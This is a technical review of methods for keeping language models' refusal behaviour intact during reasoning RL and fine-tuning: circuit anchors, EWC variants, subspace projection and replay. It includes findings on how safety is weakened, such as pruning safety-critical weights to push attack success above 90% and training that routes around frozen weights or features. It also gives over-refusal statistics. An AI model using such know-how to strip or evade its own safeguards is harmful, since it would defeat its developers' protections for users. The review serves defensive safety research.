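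Three instruction-tuned models initially refused 96% to 99% of the AdvBench requests. Without the penalty, their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps. After 500 steps of EVOL-RL, the rates were 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. Absolute Zero produced a similar decline.

These losses of 23 to 29 points are much larger than the rises of at most 6 points in harmful answers that Cho and colleagues measured in aligned models. Their runs were short, and the studies also used different models, prompts and judges, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

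As a separate check, Shao and colleagues tested the models that Absolute Zero's developers had released. Across four models and three general safety benchmarks, the share of safe responses fell by 3 to 12 points. These models had less room to fall, since they started at 55% to 82%. But refusals of malware requests fell much further in the two models built on Qwen's coding models, from 31.3% to 0.6% at 7 billion weights and from 32.5% to 5.0% at 14 billion. Malware requests were the harmful requests most similar to the training task, since Absolute Zero rewards a model for writing code that works.

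### Refusal with the penalty

Adding the penalty kept refusal above 95% in all three models and under both kinds of training. Liu and colleagues also trained a larger Gemma model and extended the run of the small one to 5,000 steps:

| Model | Steps | Refusal before RL | Refusal without penalty | Refusal with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 500 | 99.0% | 69.9% | above 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 500 | 98.7% | 75.4% | above 95% |
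| Llama-3.2-1B | 500 | 96.2% | 72.1% | above 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 500 | not given | 69.9% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5,000 | 98.7% | 61.2% | 95.8% |

The penalty barely lowered average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. In the 5,000-step run, the model scored 45.8% without the penalty and 45.4% with it. For the 9B model, the scores were 64.7% and 64.6%. Liu and colleagues do not give the starting scores for these two comparisons, so it is unclear how much RL improved the models. If it improved them only slightly, the small drop in accuracy is less impressive.

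Without the penalty, Gemma-2-2B lost 23 points in the first 500 steps of the long run and only another 14 in the following 4,500. The decline slowed, so Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law, in which damage accelerates, does not describe a run of this length.

Liu and colleagues also compared the penalty with a more obvious defence, using a separate reward model (Beaver-Cost) to penalise unsafe outputs during RL. The reward model slowed the loss of refusal but also reduced the gains in reasoning. They report the comparison only in words and a plot, apparently for a single strength of the safety reward.

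The comparison may not be fair. Liu and colleagues' formula applies the safety reward to answers that the model generates during training. If these are all answers to reasoning problems, few will be harmful and the reward will have little to correct. The circuit penalty uses separate reference prompts, which the paper does not describe. These prompts probably include harmful requests, since the safety features would otherwise be mostly inactive. A better comparison would penalise changes in the model's *outputs* on the same reference prompts, to show whether the circuit itself adds anything.

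### Problems with the reported numbers

The paper gives two values for the penalty strength, λ. The description of the main experiments gives 0.1, while the section on tuning λ recommends 0.8. In the tuning experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, refusal rose with λ and reached only about 90% at 0.5, so 0.1 should not have kept refusal above 95%.

The difference matters because of over-refusal. At 0.8, Liu and colleagues report only that the model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests. If the true figure is close to 18%, part of the apparent success comes from the model refusing too many requests of all kinds.

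The unconstrained score of 69.85% also appears twice, for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. One pass through 520 prompts could not produce this score, because 363 refusals would be 69.81% and 364 would be 70.00%. An average over repeated evaluations could explain it, but the paper doesn't mention any.

The main result is still plausible despite these problems, since the gap between the anchored and unanchored models is large everywhere. But the evidence for durability comes from one long run of one small model, without error bars. All the refusal rates come from AdvBench, whose requests are blatantly harmful. A model could keep refusing these and still become easier to jailbreak.

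### Whether the circuit stayed the right one

The anchored runs address only the protection test, not the geometric or functional ones. Liu and colleagues compared safety features with random ones when they changed activations in the aligned model, but they did not train a control model with an equally strong penalty on random features. Some of the benefit could therefore come from restraining the model in general.

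A geometric test would require scoring the features again after training. A functional test would require suppressing the original circuit in the *trained* model and checking whether refusal still fell by half.

Finding that the same features ranked highest after anchored training would not show that the circuit is stable under RL, because the penalty may have kept it in place. Examining the unconstrained model would be more informative. If its refusals still depended on the original features, the 37-point loss would look like movement along directions that mattered from the start, while dependence on other features would be evidence that the circuit had changed.

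Holding the original features in place with the penalty prevented most of the loss of refusal, which suggests that RL weakened refusal by acting through those features or changing them.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if L_anchor stays below ε, the average refusal probability changes by at most C√ε, for some constant C. But the proof assumes that refusal is approximately a function of the circuit's features alone, and that this function is the same before and after training. The refusals that survived when they zeroed the circuit contradict the first assumption. The second requires later parts of the model to keep responding to the features in the same way, which is much of what a frozen estimate needs to remain valid.

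Safety functions can move under some conditions. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that freezes a model's safety neurons, deletes the most important ones and then trains the model further. New safety neurons form elsewhere. The method deliberately creates pressure to rebuild refusal, which reasoning RL doesn't do, so the result shows only that relocation is possible.

### The evidence cited for a fixed circuit

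Liu and colleagues justify choosing the circuit only once on the grounds that fine-tuning largely preserves circuit structure. They cite *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which is about pretraining. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues note in a footnote that they do not study fine-tuning or other post-training.

Tigges and colleagues used public checkpoints of the Pythia models to follow them through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. They looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In this task, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name.

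The steps of this procedure stayed the same once the model had learned them, but the heads that carried them out changed. In the model with 160 million weights, one name-mover head took on its role after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as numbers or weekdays, lost that role late in training just as a different head took it over. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. In the larger models, the heads that made up the circuits changed less, though they could still change late in training.

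If anything, this counts against a fixed list of components. The anchor protects particular features rather than the procedure they carry out, so if refusal kept working while different components took over, the list would become outdated without anyone noticing. But pretraining on 300 billion tokens changes a model far more than RL does, so swaps like these may be rare in RL. Tigges and colleagues also warn that more complex tasks could behave differently, and refusal is surely more complex than picking a name.

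Studies differ on how much fine-tuning changes a model's circuits. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on arithmetic that they initially did badly. The components in the arithmetic circuit stayed similar, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Earlier studies, on tasks the models could already do, found that fine-tuning mostly adds a few components. Changed connections are a problem for an anchor because a feature can stay just as active while later layers stop using it for refusal.

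The circuit for the trained task seems even less stable under RL. *Thinking Sparks!* recomputed a model's mathematics circuit every 100 steps. The heads that supervised training added mostly stayed, but GRPO kept activating heads and dropping them again, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. Unlike a refusal circuit, however, this circuit was under direct pressure from the reward.

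### Why freezing weights failed

An older experiment seems to contradict the anchored runs. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the individual weights that support safety in Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight by |W·∂L/∂W|, the absolute value of the weight times the slope of the loss on refusals. They then selected the weights that ranked high for safety but not for general ability.

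Deleting less than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. When Wei and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring safety weights without excluding those needed for general ability, accuracy dropped to about 35%.

They then tried the reverse, freezing the most important safety weights and fine-tuning the rest of the model on a few harmless instructions. The table gives the attack success rate:

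| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing parameters helped preserve safety when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples but hardly helped with 100, even when two thirds of the model was frozen. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

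*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) repeats the conclusion that freezing does not generally prevent attacks. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes more recent freezing methods as effective at maintaining baseline safety, but says they limit how well the model adapts.

### Why holding activations can work better

A small extension of the two-weight model shows how training can weaken refusal even when some weights are frozen. Let the refusal logit be z = a·b − c, where c is a new weight that pushes toward compliance. At the start a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, so the model refuses 95% of the time. By Wei and colleagues' score, a and b each have an importance of 0.14 and c has none, because its value is zero. If a developer freezes the "safety-critical" weights a and b, training can still raise c to 2.5, which lowers the logit to 0.5 and the refusal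 rate to 62%.

A penalty on the activation z would increase as soon as z changed, whichever weight caused the change. Here z has moved from 3 to 0.5, and the penalty grows with the square of that distance. Holding activations therefore constrains what the model computes for harmful prompts at every step, and it can penalize changes that arise through pathways that did not exist when the developer chose the features.

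The penalized activation has to come after the point where the new pathway joins. A penalty only on b, the early detection of harm, would stay at zero while c grew. Liu and colleagues' circuit draws on transcoders for every layer, so it probably includes features late enough to react to most such changes. The penalty would still not detect a change after the last selected feature.

The example also shows why Fisher-weighted anchors would not necessarily fail as freezing did. The score |W·∂L/∂W| estimates the effect of deleting a weight, so it is zero for a weight that is already zero. Fisher importance measures the effect of changing the weight, and it is 0.045 for both a and c. An EWC penalty would therefore restrain c, but only weakly, because Fisher importance is small when the model refuses with near certainty.

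The two experiments differ in training method as well as in what they held fixed. Wei and colleagues used supervised training, which moves weights further than RL usually does, so the anchor may have succeeded partly because RL moved the weights less.

### A fixed set of features that training got around

Supervised training can defeat activation penalties as well. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly in general. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to give wrong financial advice. They first used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in one middle layer that could both cause and reverse the wider misalignment, then penalised any movement of these features in the harmful direction.

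This worked well for one pass through the data. Ordinary training produced misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated test prompts. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%, and a very strong one cut it to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried penalising random features or those that had changed most, a control missing from the circuit-anchor experiments. These penalties reduced misalignment only partially or not at all.

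With more passes through the data, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations:

- The features' meaning had drifted. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.
- Later layers had learned to get around the constrained one. Freezing all the later layers did not stop the misalignment from returning, so this was not necessary.
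- The 20 features had never covered every route to misalignment in that layer. A new search found other features there that could also control the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment consistently lower.

The evidence favours incomplete coverage. On this explanation, the original features still mattered, but the list omitted others that the model reached only with longer training. A short test would not have revealed the problem.

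Liu and colleagues' anchor covers more than 1% of all features, across many layers, while *BLOCK-EM* penalised 20 out of more than 60,000 features in a single layer. *BLOCK-EM*'s training data also rewarded harmful advice directly, which pushed the model strongly towards finding another route to it. A reward for correct mathematics creates no such pressure, which may be why the circuit anchor lasted 5,000 steps.

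## Estimating the safety-critical directions again during training

If the safety-critical directions change during training, a developer can estimate them again. *SafeAnchor* does this after each of several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, and it keeps models safer than the same method with a frozen estimate. The gain is modest because the frozen version already prevents most of the loss of safety. However, if the model has already become less safe, the new estimate can protect the less safe behaviour. Training on a few hundred safety examples alongside the new task avoids this problem, and in supervised fine-tuning it has worked much better than EWC.

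### How the subspace update works

*SafeAnchor* adapts a chat model to medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples and about 940 updates per domain. It trains only LoRA adapters, which add the product of two small matrices, BA, to the attention weight matrices.

Before training, the method computes an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer's adapter weights. It uses 500 calibration examples, which include harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The leading eigenvectors become the columns of a matrix V. About eight of them account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, in a space that can have 131,072 dimensions. During training, the method removes the part of the task gradient g that lies in this subspace:

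g̃ = g − VVᵀg

It then puts back a fraction α = max(0, 1 − 0.5·Tr(F)) of what it removed, so that layers with little measured importance can learn more freely. A layer with a trace of 0.4 gets 80% back, and one with a trace of 2 or more gets nothing.

The method also adds a KL penalty on the calibration prompts, measured from the model at the start of the current domain. The projection does not apply to this penalty's gradient. The method also includes a refusal test after each domain. If refusal has dropped more than 5% below its original level, the model trains for another 200 steps with safety examples mixed in and the projection still in place.

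After each domain, the method computes new eigenvectors V̂ on the adapted model, using the same 500 examples. It places V and V̂ side by side in one matrix, takes the singular value decomposition, and keeps the leading singular vectors that account for 90% of the total.

This merge usually produces a subspace that lies between the old and new ones and doesn't fully contain either. Suppose an old direction and its new counterpart have a cosine of c. The decomposition replaces them with their sum, which has a squared singular value of 1 + c, and their difference, which has 1 − c. If c is 0.91 for all eight pairs, the eight sums account for 95.5% of the total, which is enough for the method to drop all the differences. The merged subspace lies halfway between the old and new ones and leaves unprotected 4.5% of the squared length of a movement along an old direction. The method keeps both the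 old and new directions only when they differ a lot.

### Updated and frozen subspaces compared

The table shows results after all three domains. The safety score is the average of three measures: refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias.

| Training | Llama 2 7B, safety | Llama 2 7B, domain tasks | Mistral 7B, safety | Mistral 7B, domain tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
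| None | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| Full method, frozen subspace | 80.1 | 61.0 | – | – |
| Full method, updated subspace | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

Updating the subspace raised the safety score by 5.1 points, about seven times the standard error over five runs. The KL penalty and the extra safety training together added only 2.8 points. The gain from updating probably didn't come from protecting more directions, because the number of protected directions stayed at about eight. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95%, which does protect more directions, added only 0.7 points.

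Still, the frozen version achieved 36.5 points of the full method's 41.6-point advantage over ordinary LoRA. EWC did poorly even with its Fisher matrix recomputed for each domain, so re-estimation isn't enough to make a weak constraint effective.

*SafeAnchor* also reports how closely the safety directions before and after training align, which most other work does not. The average cosine between the directions before and after training on each domain was 0.91 for medicine, 0.89 for law and 0.87 for programming. From the start to the end of training it was 0.82, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. At a cosine of 0.82, a frozen projection would still block about two thirds of the squared length of a movement along the new direction, which is consistent with the frozen version's fairly good safety score.

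These cosines come from models trained under the constraint, and unconstrained training might rotate the directions further. The cosines may also be between merged subspaces, which would understate the rotation because each merged subspace is partly made from the previous one.

LoRA itself may cause some of the rotation. An adapter normally starts with B = 0, so changing A has no effect and A has zero importance. A starts to matter once training has changed B because, as in the two-weight model, the importance of one factor depends on the value of the other. Training all the model's weights directly would not have this source of change, so the 5.1 points may overstate the value of re-estimation in that case.

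The programming stage rotated the subspace most, but it also came last in that run, so it is unclear whether the rotation is a reason to worry about reasoning RL on code. The paper suggests that final safety tends to be slightly lower when programming comes last, but its results show the opposite. The two orders ending in programming scored 85.2 and 85.0, and the two ending in medicine scored 83.9 and 84.1. These differences are small enough to be noise.

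Even with updated directions, the safety score kept falling by about two points per domain, reaching 81.6 after five domains and roughly 4,700 steps. The paper's figure of 91.4% for the original refusal rate on the 200 test prompts looks wrong, because 200 prompts can only give multiples of 0.5%. The combined safety score is also given as 91.4.

### Projections computed once

Other defences compute their projection once and keep it. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) freezes the weight components that matter most for the model's responses to harmful prompts and trains only the least important ones. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) applies a fixed subspace to guard models, which classify prompts as harmful or harmless.

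Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, combine a fixed projection with a penalty on activations. (This is a different group from the Peng and colleagues who studied overlap between old and new tasks.) They record the inputs X that reach a weight matrix W while the aligned model is refusing harmful prompts. They then allow only changes ΔW that leave the outputs for those inputs almost the same:

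(W + ΔW)X ≈ WX

To do this, they find the directions in which X hardly varies and project every update onto them.

The guarantee lasts only as long as the inputs stay the same. If training elsewhere in the network shifts an input from h to h + Δh, the matrix's output changes by

WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh

The projection makes the middle term close to zero. Peng and colleagues limit the first term by penalising changes in a set of sparse-autoencoder features on harmful prompts, much as the circuit anchor does. They leave out the last term because it is a product of two small changes.

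That last term shows how a frozen projection goes out of date. Suppose the original input is (1, 0), so the projection lets training change only how W handles the second coordinate. If the input later turns to (0.90, 0.44), those permitted changes affect the output at 44% of full strength. The product is negligible in a short run, but both factors can grow over thousands of steps. Peng and colleagues report less harmfulness on four chat models than with the defences they compared against, but all of these results come from supervised fine-tuning.

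### Online elastic weight consolidation

EWC has an online form that updates its estimate of each weight's importance after each task. The original method adds a separate penalty for each finished task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, pointed out that this can count early data twice, because the weights after task B already reflect the penalty for leaving task A's solution. Huszár derived a single penalty centred on the latest weights, using the sum of the Fisher matrices from all the tasks.

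Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, added a decay factor γ, slightly below 1. After task i, the running importance is

F*_i = γF*_{i−1} + F_i

and the penalty while learning the next task is

½ Σ_k γF*_{i,k} (θ_k − θ_{i,k})²

where k runs over the weights and θ_i is the vector of weights after task i.

This sum adds new estimates but doesn't correct old ones. Schwarz and colleagues note that the earlier Fisher matrices should be recomputed at the new weights, but consider this infeasible. Recomputing is much more practical for safety, because the "old task" is only a few hundred prompts. An estimate in *SafeAnchor* takes about 12 minutes for a 7B model's adapters. A developer could therefore compute a new safety Fisher matrix at regular intervals and add it to the running sum.

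However, the influence of the original estimate would soon fade. With γ = 0.9 and a new estimate every 500 steps, the original has only about 5% of the total weight after 5,000 steps (0.35 out of 6.9). The moving centre is a bigger problem because the penalty no longer counts any refusal that the model has already lost, as happens when the reference model of a KL penalty is reset.

Schwarz and colleagues tested online EWC with RL on six Atari games and a set of mazes. On the games, it protected old skills but made new ones much harder to learn. After learning one earlier game, a network trained with online EWC reached 53% of the score of a network trained on the new game alone, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 117%. Even one penalty was too restrictive, since the figure was still 57% after five earlier games, although Schwarz and colleagues attribute the problem to accumulated penalties.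 Atari games differ from each other much more than mathematics problems do, so online EWC could interfere less with new learning in reasoning RL.

### The model's own answers and fixed refusals

The choice between the model's own answers and stored refusals matters a great deal once refusal has weakened, though it may seem minor near the aligned model. With two possible answers and a refusal probability of p, the sensitivity to the refusal logit is p(1−p) for the model's own answers and (1−p)² for stored refusals. The last column shows a correction discussed below.

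| Refusal probability | Own answers | Fixed refusals | Fixed refusals, reversed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

The own-answer column gives the same value for a model that refuses 99% of the time as for one that complies 99% of the time, because this estimate measures how easily the model's current behaviour changes. If a developer re-estimates it after refusal has collapsed and also moves the penalty's centre, the new penalty will protect compliance as strongly as the original protected refusal.

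Fixed refusal targets, which *SafeAnchor* uses, avoid this symmetry because their importances keep growing as refusal fails. But these importances no longer measure the curvature of the divergence from the aligned model. At a refusal probability of 0.99, they are about a hundred times too small to match it. Fixed targets also don't solve the problem of the moving centre. A penalty centred on a model that refuses 10% of the time resists movement back towards refusal, and the large importances strengthen that resistance.

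In the two-weight model, re-estimation captures the curvature of the safety loss but misses its slope. After training lowers the refusal probability from 0.95 to 0.62, the true safety loss has a curvature of 0.24 with respect to the refusal logit, the same as the own-answer estimate. It also has a slope of 0.62 − 0.95 = −0.33, so raising the logit would reduce the loss. A penalty centred on the current weights has no slope there, so it doesn't push the model back towards refusal. To compute the missing slope, the developer needs the aligned model's answers to harmful prompts.

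Sampling the model's own answers is also unreliable when refusal is nearly certain. Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher matrix exactly on fewer examples rather than approximating it on more. That is possible with ten image classes but not with free text, where a developer has to sample. If the model refuses 99% of the time, the rare compliant answers contribute 99% of the Fisher value. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no compliant answers, in which case the estimate is about 100 times too small.

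### Vanishing importances and two corrections

Liu and Chang trace the vanishing importances to the gradient of the usual classification loss. The gradient with respect to the logit of output k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the model's probability for that output and y_k is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others. EWC squares this difference, so an error probability of 1% reduces the importance by a factor of 10,000.

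The correction, EWC-DR ("Done Right"), reverses the sign of every logit when computing the importances. A confident correct answer then produces the large gradient that a confident mistake normally would. With two answers, the factor (1−p)² becomes p², as in the last column of the table. The importances are therefore large while the model still refuses, but vanish after it has learned to comply. This makes EWC-DR better suited to estimating importances on the aligned model than after refusal has weakened.

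Reversal may also work less well when there are many possible outputs. Suppose the logits are 5 for the correct output, 0 for a second and −8 for a third, which is therefore very unlikely. Reversal gives the third output a probability of 0.9997, so the weights behind it get almost as much protection as those behind the correct one. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so reversal could end up protecting the weights behind irrelevant ones. Liu and Chang tested image classification and vision-language instruction tuning, but not refusal or RL.

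Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, offers a more general correction. It divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the model's output:

M = average of ggᵀ / (s + τ)

Here g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weights, s is the squared size of the output gradient, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each example then counts about equally, however confident the model is. On ImageNet-R, an image-classification benchmark, this raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). Wiest also reports that it outperformed EWC-DR.

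For refusal, the main benefit of normalisation is probably that it balances the prompts. A blatant request that the model refuses 99% of the time has a fixed-refusal importance of 0.0001, and a borderline one that it refuses 60% of the time has 0.16, so the borderline request counts 1,600 times as much. Increasing the penalty strength λ could correct importances that were all too small by the same factor, but it can't change this ratio. Normalisation can, although a frozen estimate still won't follow directions that rotate later.

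Small importances could also weaken *SafeAnchor*'s projection. Its formula for α restores more of the task gradient when the Fisher trace is small, which can happen because the model refuses confidently. The layers that support the most confident refusals could therefore get the least protection.

Schwarz and colleagues say that more deterministic policies have *larger* Fisher matrices. This seems to contradict the earlier claim about confidence, but both can be true. In the two-weight model with b = 1, the importance of b is p(1−p)a². It rises from 0.20 at a = 1 to 0.44 at a = 2.4, where the model refuses 92% of the time, then falls to 0.09 at a = 6, where it refuses 99.8% of the time. Schwarz and colleagues normalise each Fisher matrix before adding it to the running sum, so that tasks with large matrices don't dominate. Normalising would matter for safety too, because sensitivity rises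 when refusal weakens, and unnormalised estimates from a less safe model would therefore outweigh the original estimate.

### Replaying safety examples

Instead of estimating importances, a developer can keep some safety examples in the training data, which is called replay. *Unforgotten Safety* compares replay with EWC. The researchers first taught Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on ordinary tasks. For the replay methods, they kept safety examples equal to 5% of the new data, or 250 for grade-school mathematics and 500 for code. The attack success rate is an average over three sets of harmful requests.

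| Method | Attack success after mathematics | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success after code | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |

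EWC preserved little safety on mathematics and blocked most of the learning on code. Tuning its strength better for each task might have helped, but replay depended much less on a lucky choice of settings. Dark experience replay stores the aligned model's logits on the safety examples and penalises departures from them. This provides the gradient that a re-centred Fisher penalty lacks, at every step and without assuming which directions matter.

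A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) re-estimates one safety direction at every training step instead of freezing a subspace. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on stored safety examples. If the task update would increase that loss, A-GEM removes the component of the update along that gradient. The projection divides by the gradient's squared length, so it depends only on the gradient's direction, even when the gradient is tiny. A-GEM worked far better than EWC, which freezes an importance estimate for every weight, although the methods also differ in other ways.

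Learning without forgetting uses no safety examples. Instead, it keeps the model's final hidden states on the new data close to those of the aligned model. Its low attack success rates suggest that an anchor doesn't need harmful prompts, but it also lost the most mathematics accuracy. When 20% of the mathematics data was harmful, its attack success rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for dark experience replay.

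Replay increases over-refusal. In a related test where 10% of the mathematics data was harmful, the model trained with dark experience replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with the learning without forgetting method.

Replay looks much weaker in *SafeAnchor*'s experiments than in *Unforgotten Safety*'s, although both papers found that EWC performs poorly. In *SafeAnchor*, mixing in 10% safety examples gave a safety score of only 64.8. Those examples came from BeaverTails, while *Unforgotten Safety* replayed examples from the dataset it had used for safety training. The papers also used different learning rates, numbers of domains and safety measures.

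Weight penalties may still help in combination with other methods. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained language models on 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence. The best single method retained 8.1% of the answers, while a combination of replay, output matching, a weight penalty and merged LoRA updates retained 34.9%. Replay and merging contributed most. The previous version of the model generated the replay examples. Using this kind of replay to preserve safety would bring back the problem of own-answer estimates, because a model that had stopped refusing would generate compliant answers and then be trained on them.

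### Restoring safety after reasoning training

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that restricting weight updates won't work for reasoning training, because learning to reason takes longer training and larger weight changes than ordinary instruction tuning. If they are right, better estimates of the safety-critical directions won't help, since any constraint strong enough to preserve refusal will also keep the model from learning to reason.

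They offer little direct evidence for this claim, which fits supervised training better than RL. Distillation changes the weights a lot, but thousands of RL steps in ProRL changed the weight matrices by only about 0.3% of their size. The circuit anchor also preserved refusal for 5,000 steps with almost no loss of accuracy compared with unconstrained RL.

Their alternative is to train for reasoning without safety constraints and restore safety afterwards. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B and 14B models on refusals, using rank-1 LoRA adapters, the smallest possible. The best 7B versions matched or exceeded the original model's reasoning scores, with safety scores about 0.03 below those from training all the weights. The 14B model lost a little reasoning accuracy and was about as safe as with full training. The safety test contained only harmful requests, so it didn't measure whether the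 models had started to refuse harmless ones.

This makes a frozen estimate less necessary if the developer only needs the final model to be safe. But it doesn't protect the model during reasoning training, when developers may already be using checkpoints or letting the model act in realistic environments. The safety training was also supervised, and the reasoning models were distilled rather than trained with RL themselves.

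Apart from the Atari and maze experiments, all the comparisons of weight penalties, updated subspaces and replay in this section used supervised training. *SafeAnchor* re-estimates the protected directions at the end of each domain, but a long reasoning RL run has no such natural stopping points, so a developer would have to choose a schedule or wait for refusal to drop. Storing the directions also takes a lot of memory when training all the weights. Eight directions per matrix take as much storage as eight copies of the model, or about 112 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at 16 bits each. EWC's diagonal estimate needs two copies, one for the old weights and one for their importances, while replay needs only a few hundred stored examples.
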